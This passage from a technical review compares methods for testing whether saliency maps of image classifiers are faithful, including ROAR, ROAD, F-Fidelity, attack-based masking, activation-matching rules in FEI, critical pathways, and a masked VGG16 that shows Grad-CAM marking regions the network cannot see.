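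A test should measure only the class information in the remaining pixels once the mask, the record of which pixels were replaced, is known. But the mask can also carry class information, and any of it that the altered picture reveals leaks into the result. If the replacement pixels are a constant colour, the gaps are easy to see, so all of the mask's class information leaks in. This matters most when a network trains on the altered pictures, because it can then learn to predict the class from the gaps.

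### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues deal with unfamiliar pictures by making them familiar. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures, then repeat for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

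Accuracy should fall faster when the map is better. The test takes a lot of computation. Comparing 18 versions of saliency methods on three datasets required creating 540 altered datasets and training five networks for each setting.

The first test of retraining used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and removed the inputs in the worst possible order, uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell early without retraining, even though the removed inputs were useless, but with retraining it stayed flat until all 12 uninformative inputs (75% of the total) were gone.

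Input gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random order on photographs. SmoothGrad did no better. Two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, beat the random order by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

ROAR measures how much a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, not which pixels the original network used. Suppose a network recognises taxis only by the sign on the roof, and a map correctly marks the sign. With the sign removed from every picture, a new network can learn to recognise taxis by their yellow paint. Accuracy stays high, so the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different network and that redundant evidence can hide a map's quality. They argue that if accuracy does drop, the removed pixels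 were very likely informative to the original network. This is still uncertain because the new network may need information that the original one ignored.

ROAR also gives better scores to maps that select solid regions. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of the pixels from photographs of birds, either individually at random or as a single random rectangle. After retraining, the network's accuracy was 71.0% with individual pixels removed and 28.2% with the rectangle removed. Neither choice contains any information about the network, but the rectangle would score far better as an explanation under ROAR.

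They then blurred real saliency maps, and the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about it, but it could still make a ranking more accurate by averaging out noise. This result alone therefore doesn't prove that the improvement was spurious. The rectangles are clearer evidence of a bias. Smoothness also predicted the scores of unblurred maps closely, with an $R^2$ between 0.82 and 0.95 depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

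This bias may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar case, in which Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method until the researchers smoothed that method's maps.

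### Filling the gap from its surroundings

Rong and colleagues try to hide the gap instead. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x$$

If the four direct neighbours have the value 0.6 and the four diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their regularity.

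Filling in removed pixels by interpolation instead of with a constant value made the results much more consistent. Eight saliency methods on CIFAR-10 were ranked by removing the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) and the least relevant first (LeRF). After retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a constant value and 0.61 with interpolation. Interpolation also made retraining largely unnecessary, because the rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 for MoRF and 0.94 for LeRF. Evaluating one method without retraining took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

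However, interpolation can restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove. Directly adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 images have a correlation of 0.89, so interpolation gives an isolated missing pixel nearly its original value. ROAD therefore measures the effect of losing detail that can't be estimated from the surrounding pixels. This puts maps that select scattered pixels at a disadvantage, and it may be why blurring the maps improved the ROAD score in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

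### Fine-tuning on random gaps

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the classifier on pictures with random pixels missing, up to a share $\beta$ of each picture. This prepares the copy for missing pixels without using any saliency maps. Because the pixels are removed at random, the copy can't learn to connect the shape of a gap with a class. The researchers then test every saliency method on this same copy.

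The test itself removes a random selection of the top-ranked pixels and never exceeds the share used in fine-tuning. For a picture of $n$ pixels, of which $s$ count as top-ranked, the share of them to remove is

$$\alpha^{+} = \min\left(\alpha,\; \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share the evaluator would like to remove. For example, with 1,000 pixels and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 100 missing pixels. Removing half of the top 400 would exceed it, so the test removes only a quarter of them.

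To check the test, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to maps from one saliency method. A good test should give noisier maps lower scores, so the rank correlation between noise and score should be −1. The table shows the correlations when the evaluator removes the top-ranked pixels.

| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
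| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the wrong order. This is surprising because ROAR tends to rank smooth maps higher, although Song and colleagues' results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive. Zheng and colleagues suggest that leakage is one cause, which would make sense because noise breaks up the outline from which a retrained network could identify the class.

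F-Fidelity did better in all three cases, but each comparison involved only one saliency method and degraded versions of it. Ranking different methods correctly may be harder. The test also measures what matters to a fine-tuned copy of the network, and training on pictures with gaps may teach that copy to rely on more kinds of evidence than the original did.

### Attacking pixels instead of removing them

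Nieradzik and colleagues avoid gaps altogether. They change each pixel value by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, up or down, whichever direction raises the network's error $L$:

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{255}\,\mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

A person can't see the change the attack makes to a picture, but it is often enough to change the predicted class. Pictures for which it isn't enough are skipped. The test starts from the fully attacked picture, restores the original pixel values in the order given by the saliency map, and averages the class probability. A higher average is better. The probability rose or stayed level in 96.7% of the steps, whereas in the deletion test it fell or stayed level in only 64.8%.

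A random map and the output of an edge detector served as a sanity check. Both ignore the network, so they should take the last two places. The attack test ranked the random map last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations of dataset and network, while deletion ranked the random map last in only two.

SmoothGrad had the best average score (0.562), followed by plain gradients (0.544), while the best CAM method, Grad-CAM++, reached 0.496. The design of the test probably explains much of this. For such a small change, the error rises by approximately

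$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{255}\sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Restoring pixel $i$ therefore undoes a change in the output proportional to the size of the gradient there, so the best order for restoring pixels is close to the order given by the gradient map. But the gradient can be zero at a feature that determined the output, as in the function that rises to 1 and then goes flat. This test would treat such a feature as unimportant, because it measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes instead of how much the network relies on the feature.

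AIM (adversarial information masking) combines an attack with the usual removal orders. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, first attack the whole picture in ten steps, with enough strength to bring accuracy down to about chance. They then copy the attacked values $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$ into the pixels that the map selects:

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot x^{\mathrm{adv}}$$

Here $M$ is 1 at the selected pixels and 0 elsewhere. They replace up to half of the picture's pixels in both MoRF and LeRF order, average the gap between the two accuracy curves, and divide the result by the accuracy lost when every pixel is replaced.

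Another control, which works for any masking operator, is a random saliency map. It ranks pixels arbitrarily, so the gap between its MoRF and LeRF curves should be zero. The table gives averages over three image datasets and three networks. The MoRF score measures how far accuracy falls when the top-ranked pixels are replaced first, and higher is better.

| Filling | Gap, random map | Gap, Grad-CAM | MoRF score, random map | MoRF score, Grad-CAM |
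|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −0.001 | 0.555 | 0.763 | 0.762 |
| Interpolation | 0.022 | 0.596 | 0.535 | 0.800 |
| AIM | 0.000 | 0.533 | 0.527 | 0.724 |

On images, filling with zeros passes the random-map control as well as AIM does, but its MoRF score doesn't distinguish Grad-CAM from a random map. Zeros do a lot of damage wherever they are placed, and the control subtracts one curve from the other, which cancels the damage common to both. The control can therefore show whether a masking operator favours one removal order, but not whether it leaves the network working normally. AIM's advantage on the control is clearer for other kinds of data. In recordings of brain activity over time, the gap between the random map's curves was 0.126 with zeros and 0.003 with AIM.

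Hsieh and colleagues measured consistency by correlating the rankings of saliency methods under MoRF and LeRF. AIM gave the highest correlation in 30 of 48 settings, but most of these settings involved sound or brain recordings. For images, AIM was highest in only 5 of 9 settings. Interpolation was highest in the other 4, including all three networks tested on ImageNet, where its correlations were 0.76 to 0.82, against 0.49 to 0.61 for AIM.

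AIM measures how vulnerable the selected pixels are to an attack. The attack may add evidence for another class without removing evidence for the original class, so a region can score highly even if it contributed little to the original decision.

### Leaving patches out of a transformer

Convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels, so the evaluator has to replace any pixels that are removed. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that vision transformers don't need replacement pixels. Each token is labelled with its position, so the evaluator can drop the tokens of the removed patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows masked images that a ResNet-50 assigned to plausible but wrong classes, while transformers that dropped the masked tokens still classified them correctly.

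Attention masking has much the same effect. It sets the attention weights of the removed patches to zero and rescales the others. If $s_j$ is the attention score of patch $j$, and $m_j$ is 0 for a removed patch and 1 otherwise, the new weight is

$$a_j = \frac{m_j\, e^{s_j}}{\sum_k m_k\, e^{s_k}}$$

If three patches have equal scores, each has a weight of ⅓, and removing one gives the other two ½ each. Removing a patch this way comes close to what a removal test is meant to measure, because no replacement colour enters the calculation. However, the network may not have seen incomplete sets of patches in training, and the positions of the remaining tokens still show where the gap is.

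*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how much the choice of replacement pixels can change the result. The researchers tested seven saliency methods on a transformer-based classifier with an accuracy of 0.57, using 1,022 breast MRI samples labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant. The table shows the deletion scores of three methods and a random map (lower is better).

| Map | Black | Lowest intensity in the image | White | Attention masking |
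|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM was barely better than the random map, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention masking, Grad-CAM was much better than the random map, whose score rose from 0.355 to 0.512 while Grad-CAM's hardly changed (0.347 to 0.336). All the scores for black patches are close to one third, the average a three-class network would reach if its output no longer depended on the picture. The first few black patches probably removed that dependence wherever they fell.

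The "black" in this study was also unusually extreme, outside the range of intensities in the test images. Using the lowest intensity in each image instead was enough to separate Grad-CAM (0.323) from the random map (0.476). A realistic constant may solve much of the problem for networks that don't allow attention masking, at least in scans with a dark background.

The study also separates class-specific maps from class-agnostic ones. Attention Rollout gives the same map for every class, but the deletion test tracks confidence in one class, which favors Grad-CAM because its map is made for that class. To compare the two kinds more fairly, the researchers averaged the class-specific maps over all three classes. With attention masking, this worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475 and that of Gradient Attention Rollout, which adds gradients to Attention Rollout, from 0.336 to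 0.409. Attention Rollout itself scored 0.413. Much of the original lead therefore seems to come from making the map for a specific class, though some of the loss could also come from the averaging, which used absolute gradients instead of Grad-CAM's ReLU.

A map can be faithful to an inaccurate classifier, so the classifier's low accuracy doesn't invalidate these results. But the study used only one network and 116 test samples, so its ranking of methods may not hold for other networks or data.

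### Why the studies name different winners

| Study | What replaces the pixels | Best method on images |
|---|---|---|
| Hooker and colleagues | Average colour, then retraining | SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad |
| Rong and colleagues | Interpolation with noise | SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, among others |
| Nieradzik and colleagues | Original values restored after a one-step attack | SmoothGrad |
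| Hsieh and colleagues | Values from a ten-step attack | Smooth Grad-CAM++ |
| *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* | Nothing (attention masking) | Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout |

The studies disagree partly because they tested different methods. Neither Hooker and colleagues nor Rong and colleagues tested any CAM methods, and the breast MRI study didn't test SmoothGrad.

SmoothGrad did worse than random on ROAR but best in other tests, and leakage is a likely explanation. In Rong and colleagues' retraining experiments, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients came last of four related methods under MoRF when removed pixels were filled with a constant colour. The class could be predicted from its masks with almost 80% accuracy, so a retrained network could use them to stay accurate. The same method came first when the pixels were filled by interpolation, which hid the masks.

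The two tests based on attacks also rank the methods differently. Nieradzik and colleagues ranked SmoothGrad above every CAM method, but on AIM SmoothGrad had a gap of only 0.404, compared with 0.533 for Grad-CAM. The strength of the attack may be the reason. A change of one step in 255 is small enough for the gradient to predict its effect, which favours gradient maps. AIM's attack is strong enough to bring accuracy down to chance, so the gradient at the original picture predicts its effect less well. Smooth Grad-CAM++ scored best on AIM with a gap of 0.538, but its lead of 0.005 over Grad-CAM was far smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.1 across datasets and networks.

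## Comparing hidden activations before and after masking

Removal tests record only the network's output, so they can't show whether a masked picture reaches it by a different internal route. Zhang and McMillan therefore look at the layers directly. They run the original picture and a masked copy through the same network and compare the activations layer by layer. One measure is the mean squared error (MSE), taken over activations instead of map scores. The other is cosine similarity. If unit $j$ of a layer has the activation $h_j$ for the original and $\tilde{h}_j$ for the masked copy, it is

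$$\cos = \frac{\sum_j h_j \tilde{h}_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j h_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \tilde{h}_j^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the activations keep the same proportions, even if all of them are weaker.

Zhang and McMillan take the masked copies from the steps of an insertion test that starts with a canvas of zeros, which is a uniform grey once the usual preprocessing is undone. They compare the hidden activations at each step with those for the unmasked image and average the results. Even the best map has a sizeable error because the early images are mostly grey, so the scores are only useful for comparing maps.

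### What counts as a close match

Suppose a layer has three units, which detect ears, bricks and collars, and the logit for "dog" is twice the ear activation plus twice the collar activation. The original picture shows a dog without a collar in front of a brick wall. The table compares three masked versions with the original.

| What the network receives | Ears, bricks, collar | Logit | MSE | Cosine |
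|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 2, 3, 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the dog | 2, 0, 0 | 4 | 3.00 | 0.55 |
| Only bricks, cut out in the shape of a collar | 0, 3, 2 | 4 | 2.67 | 0.69 |
| Everything at half strength | 1, 1.5, 0 | 2 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

A faithful map should produce the version with only the dog, since the bricks don't affect the logit. But that version scores worse on both measures than the one with the fake collar, because losing the bricks is weighted the same as any other change of that size.

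Zhang and McMillan recognized this problem in an earlier version of the paper, *Toward Faithfulness-guided Ensemble Interpretation of Neural Network*, where they decided against using the similarity of activations as a training objective because it would discourage the removal of irrelevant features. Similarity can still work as a measurement if the invented activations are large compared with the unavoidable losses. Squaring the errors helps a little. An activation can't fall below zero after a ReLU, so losing a feature adds at most $h_j^2$ to the sum of squared errors, but an activation can overshoot without such a limit.

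### A map built to maximise insertion

To build the insertion-optimised map described earlier, Zhang and McMillan replace the sorting of pixels with five soft masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the picture. Each mask $\alpha$ gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, and the network receives the blend

$$\tilde{x} = \alpha \odot x + (1-\alpha)\odot R$$

where $R$ is a plain canvas whose colour changes at random during the optimisation. An optimiser adjusts the mask to raise the class logit, while a penalty keeps the mask's total close to the required share. The masks are nested, so a pixel in the 10% mask is also in the larger ones. The final map is the sum of the five. A pixel that is fully in all of them gets a score of 5, and one that is only in the two largest gets a score of 2.

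With this much freedom, the optimiser can use the mask to add new evidence to the picture. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) took a photograph that VGG16 classified as an agama, a kind of lizard, and found a mask that made the network classify it as a limousine. The mask's pattern was so faint that they had to amplify it seven times to show it in print.

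Their remedy, part of a method called FGVis, is to let a unit respond to the masked picture only if it also responded to the original, and no more strongly:

$$0 \le \tilde{h}_j \le h_j \quad \text{if } h_j \ge 0$$

With this limit in place, they could no longer produce a limousine. Wagner and colleagues present the filter as a replacement for smoothing and hand-tuned penalties. *HyenaPixel* (2024) uses the filter to compare convolutional networks with transformers, but it still adds noise to the input and normalises the gradients, so the filter alone may not always be enough.

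### Four ways to hold activations in place

Zhang and McMillan combine the five masks with a similar filter in their own method, FEI (faithfulness-guided ensemble interpretation). During backpropagation, the filter sets the gradient to zero at any unit whose activation would move in an unwanted direction. They tried four versions of this rule.

| Variant | Which updates it blocks |
|---|---|
| VM (value matching) | Those that move an activation further from its original value, in either direction |
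| IVM (inactivated value matching) | Those that raise an activation already above its original value |
| AVM (activated value matching) | Those that lower an activation already at or below its original value |
| IBM (inactivated binary matching) | Those that raise a unit that was inactive for the original picture |

For example, if the collar detector has risen from 0 to 0.5, VM, IVM and IBM all stop it from rising further, but AVM doesn't. If the ear detector has risen from 2 to 3, IBM, like AVM, lets it keep rising, because it was active to begin with.

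VM is the strictest of the four, and it is closely related to the squared-error measurement. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the optimiser's loss with respect to $\tilde{h}_j$. Adding the penalty $\sum_j |g_j|\,|\tilde{h}_j - h_j|$ to the loss, with the weights $|g_j|$ held fixed, changes this gradient to

$$g_j + |g_j|\,\mathrm{sgn}(\tilde{h}_j - h_j) = 2g_j \ \text{ or } \ 0$$

The two terms cancel when the update would increase the distance from the original activation, and add when the update would reduce that distance. Apart from the factor of 2, which only changes the step size, this is the VM rule. VM therefore optimises for small activation differences, so its low activation error is weak evidence that its maps are faithful. The results for the unconstrained version and for older methods are more informative.

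### Results on VGG16

The unconstrained version, which uses the five masks without any of these rules, had the best insertion score on ImageNet photographs (0.729, against 0.512 for VM). The next table shows how closely the activations in the last convolutional block of VGG16 matched the originals.

| Map | MSE (lower is better) | Cosine (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VM | 0.545 | 0.688 |
| IVM | 0.567 | 0.656 |
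| Grad-CAM++ | 0.573 | 0.640 |
| IBM | 0.629 | 0.658 |
| RISE | 0.731 | 0.561 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.755 | 0.537 |
| AVM | 0.952 | 0.628 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.173 | 0.260 |
| Unconstrained | 3.619 | 0.344 |

The unconstrained version has the largest squared error, more than six times that of VM. Grad-CAM++ has a smaller squared error than IBM and AVM, even though it was not designed to match activations. This result depends on the network, since all four variants did better than Grad-CAM++ on ResNet50 (0.399 to 0.435, against 0.495).

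However, Integrated Gradients has the lowest cosine similarity, both here and on ResNet50, where it scores 0.485 against the unconstrained version's 0.592. The unconstrained version's huge squared error and middling cosine similarity suggest that its optimised pictures activate many units much more strongly than the original picture did. Integrated Gradients seems instead to produce activations of a more ordinary size but in the wrong proportions.

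The damage starts early in the network. When Zhang and McMillan applied the VM rule only to layers 1–4, the error in the last block was 0.610, so these layers account for about 98% of the improvement from 3.619 to 0.545. The insertion score was also higher than with the full rule (0.550 against 0.512). Applying the rule only to layers 16–30 gave a higher error (0.717) and a lower insertion score (0.430). Correcting the later layers apparently comes too late, because the early layers have already responded to invented edges and textures.

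### Is the measure just rewarding smooth maps?

Smooth, coarse maps may have an advantage here that is unrelated to faithfulness. A solid region restored on a grey canvas looks like part of the original picture, whereas scattered pixels are surrounded by artificial edges that activate edge detectors in the network's early layers.

The early layers of VGG16 fit this explanation well. In the earliest layer measured, the squared error was 0.762 for Grad-CAM++, 2.823 for the unconstrained version and 3.164 for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients doesn't optimise the insertion score, so its error can't come from exploiting the test. However, like the unconstrained version, it tends to select scattered pixels. On 100 pictures, the largest connected patch contained on average only 2.4% of the unconstrained version's top-ranked pixels, compared with 75.7% for VM.

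Scatter alone doesn't explain the differences in error. By the last block, the unconstrained version has three times the error of Integrated Gradients, although both select scattered pixels. Coarseness can't fully explain Grad-CAM++'s good result either, since Grad-CAM has the same coarse grid but an error of 0.755, compared with 0.573 for Grad-CAM++.

A useful control would be a smooth map that ignores the network, such as the same disc in the centre of every picture. If the disc's activation error were close to that of Grad-CAM++, small differences in this error between CAM methods would mean very little. The gap between the unconstrained version and all the others is probably too large to dismiss for this reason.

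### Asking for a map of a black picture

An all-black picture contains no evidence for a limousine, so any such evidence a method finds there is an artifact of the method. Wagner and colleagues based a test on this, which Zhang and McMillan apply to one black picture. They request a map for each of 999 ImageNet classes, leaving out the class the network already predicts. The mask blends the black picture with a grey canvas. If the network's top prediction for the blend is the requested class, the method has failed for that class.

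For a single picture, the unconstrained version failed for 93% to 98% of the classes on AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, and for all of them on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. Black and grey are evidently enough to draw patterns that a network will recognise as almost any class.

Three of the four rules stopped this almost completely. VM failed for at most 0.1% of the classes on all five networks, and IVM and IBM for at most 0.4%. AVM, however, failed for 93.8% on AlexNet and 95.2% on VGG16, because it blocks only decreases, so detectors that were inactive for the black picture can still become active.

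AVM failed for 0.1% of the classes on ResNet50, 0% on GoogLeNet and 20.7% on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Zhang and McMillan suspect that branches in a network's structure limit the damage, but that other design choices, such as the activation function, can undo this protection. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it covers only a handful of networks.

ConvNeXt-Tiny also shows that a method can have a small activation error on ordinary photographs and still produce invented evidence. AVM had the smallest error of all the methods compared on that network (0.043, against 0.049 for VM and 0.050 for Grad-CAM), but it was the only one of the four variants with a substantial failure rate on the black picture.

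Passing the black-picture test is weaker evidence than failing it. VM keeps activations close to their original values, which here are those for a black picture, so the optimiser can make little progress. The disc in the centre would also pass, because it would be very unlikely to make the network detect a limousine.

### Switching off the channels behind the original prediction

Squared error and cosine similarity treat all units alike, although many have little influence on the predicted class. Zhang and McMillan therefore added a test that concentrates on the influential ones:

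1. Record the probability of the predicted class for the original picture.
2. In the last block, set to zero the channel whose loss lowers this probability most. Repeat until the probability has fallen by half.
3. Run the insertion test again with these channels switched off.
4. Divide the new insertion score by the normal one.

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{channels off}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{normal}}}$$

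If the partly restored pictures produce their logits through the same channels as the original, $\rho$ should be low. In the example of the dog and the bricks, the ear detector would be the first channel removed. The version with only the dog would then have a logit of 0, but the one with the fake collar would keep its logit of 4.

Across 3,000 images on VGG16, $\rho$ was 0.793 for the unconstrained version, 0.388 for Grad-CAM and 0.360 for VM. Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels left all the scores almost unchanged, with ratios between 0.993 and 1.001. The unconstrained version also stood out in all nine combinations of three layers and three stopping points.

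This is better evidence than the activation error that the route changed, because the clipping rules don't optimise $\rho$ and $\rho$ depends less on how scattered a map is. Integrated Gradients had the worst cosine similarity in the earlier table, but its $\rho$ was only 0.357. Its partly restored pictures produce very different activations overall, but their small score on the insertion test still depends on the original channels.

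But a map can have a low $\rho$ without being good. On VGG16, plain gradients had the lowest value (0.339), yet their insertion score was poor even with all the channels working. The ratio can be used to identify a map that gets a high insertion score by other means, but it isn't suitable for ranking the rest.

The test also works less well on transformers. For DeiT-Small, Zhang and McMillan removed patch tokens instead of channels. The ratio was 0.453 for the unconstrained version and 0.397 for VM, but AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, reached 0.467 without optimising the insertion score. Zhang and McMillan accept that this version of the test separates methods poorly, and they rely mainly on the black picture and on activations in the attention layers instead. In the last attention layer, the squared error was 0.260 for the unconstrained version, 0.116 for VM and between 0.175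 and 0.193 for the five other methods.

### Critical pathways

An older line of research starts from the network's neurons instead of the saliency map. Researchers first look for the critical pathway, the small part of a network responsible for its response to one picture, and then identify which pixels feed it. One way to find such a pathway is pruning, which searches for the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network.

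*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed that pruning can go wrong in much the same way as optimising a map for insertion. If pruning removes a neuron that was inhibiting another, the inhibited neuron becomes active and may help to restore the output, although it played no part in the original decision.

One pruning algorithm is designed to keep neurons that were silent for the original picture, by always removing the least important neuron that is still active. On VGG-16, about 69% of the neurons in the resulting pathways had been silent for the original picture. This is a deliberately extreme case, but such neurons also made up about 8% of the pathways from an existing pruning method, even with its more favourable starting values.

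Khakzar and colleagues instead choose neurons by their contribution to the original response. The simpler of their two estimates multiplies a neuron's activation $a_j$ by the gradient of the output $\Phi$:

$$c_j = \left| a_j \, \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a_j} \right|$$

This approximates how much the output would change if the neuron were set to zero. In the picture of the dog, the activations are 2, 3 and 0 and the gradients are 2, 0 and 2, so the contributions are 4, 0 and 0. Only the ear detector belongs to the pathway. The brick detector is excluded because it doesn't affect the logit, and the collar detector because its activation is 0. Comparing activations alone would not rule out the brick detector.

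The other estimate applies Integrated Gradients to each neuron, with a baseline of zero. This baseline is easier to justify for neurons than for pixels, because an activation of zero after a ReLU usually means the feature is absent.

To turn the pathway into a saliency map, Khakzar and colleagues keep the top 10% of neurons in VGG-16, or the top 30% in ResNet-50. They freeze all other neurons at their original values and compute the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels through the neurons they kept. Freezing the other neurons instead of deleting them prevents inactive neurons from becoming active. It also makes the reduced network exactly linear in a small region around the input image, so the gradient is constant there. They call the resulting map the pathway gradient.

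The table compares it with Integrated Gradients on pixels and with Grad-CAM. The LeRF column records the change in the output instead of the output itself, so lower values are better in all three columns.

| Map | ROAR, CIFAR-10 | ROAR, bird photographs | LeRF, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 | 0.041 |
| Pathway gradient (Integrated Gradients on neurons) | 0.574 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
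| The same, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 | 0.009 |

Choosing neurons first greatly improves the map, which then performs as well as Grad-CAM at a much finer resolution. Khakzar and colleagues suggest this is because a neuron responds to a group of related pixels, while a single pixel's contribution is nearly meaningless on its own.

They also take these scores to confirm that the selected pathways are the critical ones. That seems too strong, because ROAR and LeRF test only which pixels matter to a network's output. The unconstrained version of FEI shows that a map can do very well on an output test while relying on the wrong units. Smoothing the finished map also improved all three scores, much as blurring usually does on ROAR.

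A different experiment provides more direct evidence. The researchers restricted the network to one pathway and generated a picture that maximised its response. For a photograph of figs, the pathways chosen by contribution produced pictures of figs, while most of the pathways chosen by pruning produced something close to noise. The comparison relies on judging a few pictures by eye, but it examines the pathway itself.

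## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Removal tests and activation comparisons evaluate a map by how the network behaves on altered pictures. Researchers can also build a network or a dataset so that they know part of the correct map in advance. A correct map must leave a region blank if they have cut it off from the output, and must mark a region if they have made it the only useful evidence.

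### A cell the network doesn't use

The smallest example is a feature map with two cells, whose activations are 2 and 3. The class score equals the first activation, so the second cell has no influence. The gradient of the score is (1, 0). Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.5 and multiplies both activations by that average, which gives the map (1, 1.5), with the higher value on the unused cell.

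Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, avoid this with HiResCAM, which skips the averaging:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

In the example this gives (2, 0), which is correct.

They also prove that HiResCAM is exact for any network that has a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer. The class score of such a network is a weighted sum of the last activations plus a constant, and the gradient with respect to each activation is its weight. Each cell of the HiResCAM map therefore equals that cell's contribution to the score. In the example, the cells sum to 2, the actual score, whereas Grad-CAM's sum to 2.5. The proof doesn't extend to networks with several fully connected layers at the end, and it applies to cells of the last feature maps, not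 to pixels.

### A network that can't see the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, prove that Grad-CAM makes the same mistake in a simple untrained network. The network has a convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, a pooling step that keeps the largest activation in each small block, and one linear layer. They set every weight attached to the lower half of the pooled maps to zero, and draw the filters and the other weights at random from a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at position $(i,j)$ is at least

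$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m_{ij}\rVert_2$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the patch of the image under the filter, and the feature maps measure $h \times w$ before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after it. This is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, including in the half that the network can't use.

The result is a weak one because it holds only on average across random networks of this kind. In any one of them, a given unseen cell has about an even chance of being blank, since the weighted sum in a cell is as likely to be negative as positive and Grad-CAM's ReLU sets negative sums to zero. The average is positive because no negative values remain to offset the positive ones.

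To check whether training removes the problem, Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a masked version of VGG16 on ImageNet. Its last feature maps have 14 rows, and the bottom nine have no connection to the classifier. Cells in the top five rows still respond to pixels further down, because each covers a large area of the image. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no influence on the classification. The network was not trained to mislead saliency methods, and it is a fairly ordinary classifier. Its top prediction was correct for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask.

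For the test they made 100 pictures, called STACK-MIX, by joining the top of one photograph to the bottom of another photograph of the same kind of animal. This puts a second animal in the strip that the network can't see. Another 100 pictures, STACK-GEN, came from an image generator and show one animal on top of another. The score is the share of the map's norm that falls in the unseen strip:

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert M_{\text{strip}}\rVert_2}{\lVert M\rVert_2}$$

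| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A correct map scores zero. A uniform map would score about 49%, the square root of 54/224, because the norm is the square root of a sum of squares. Grad-CAM scores well below that, but it still highlights an animal that can't have affected the prediction. EigenCAM scores slightly worse than a uniform map. It shows the dominant pattern in the activations, regardless of how the classifier uses them.

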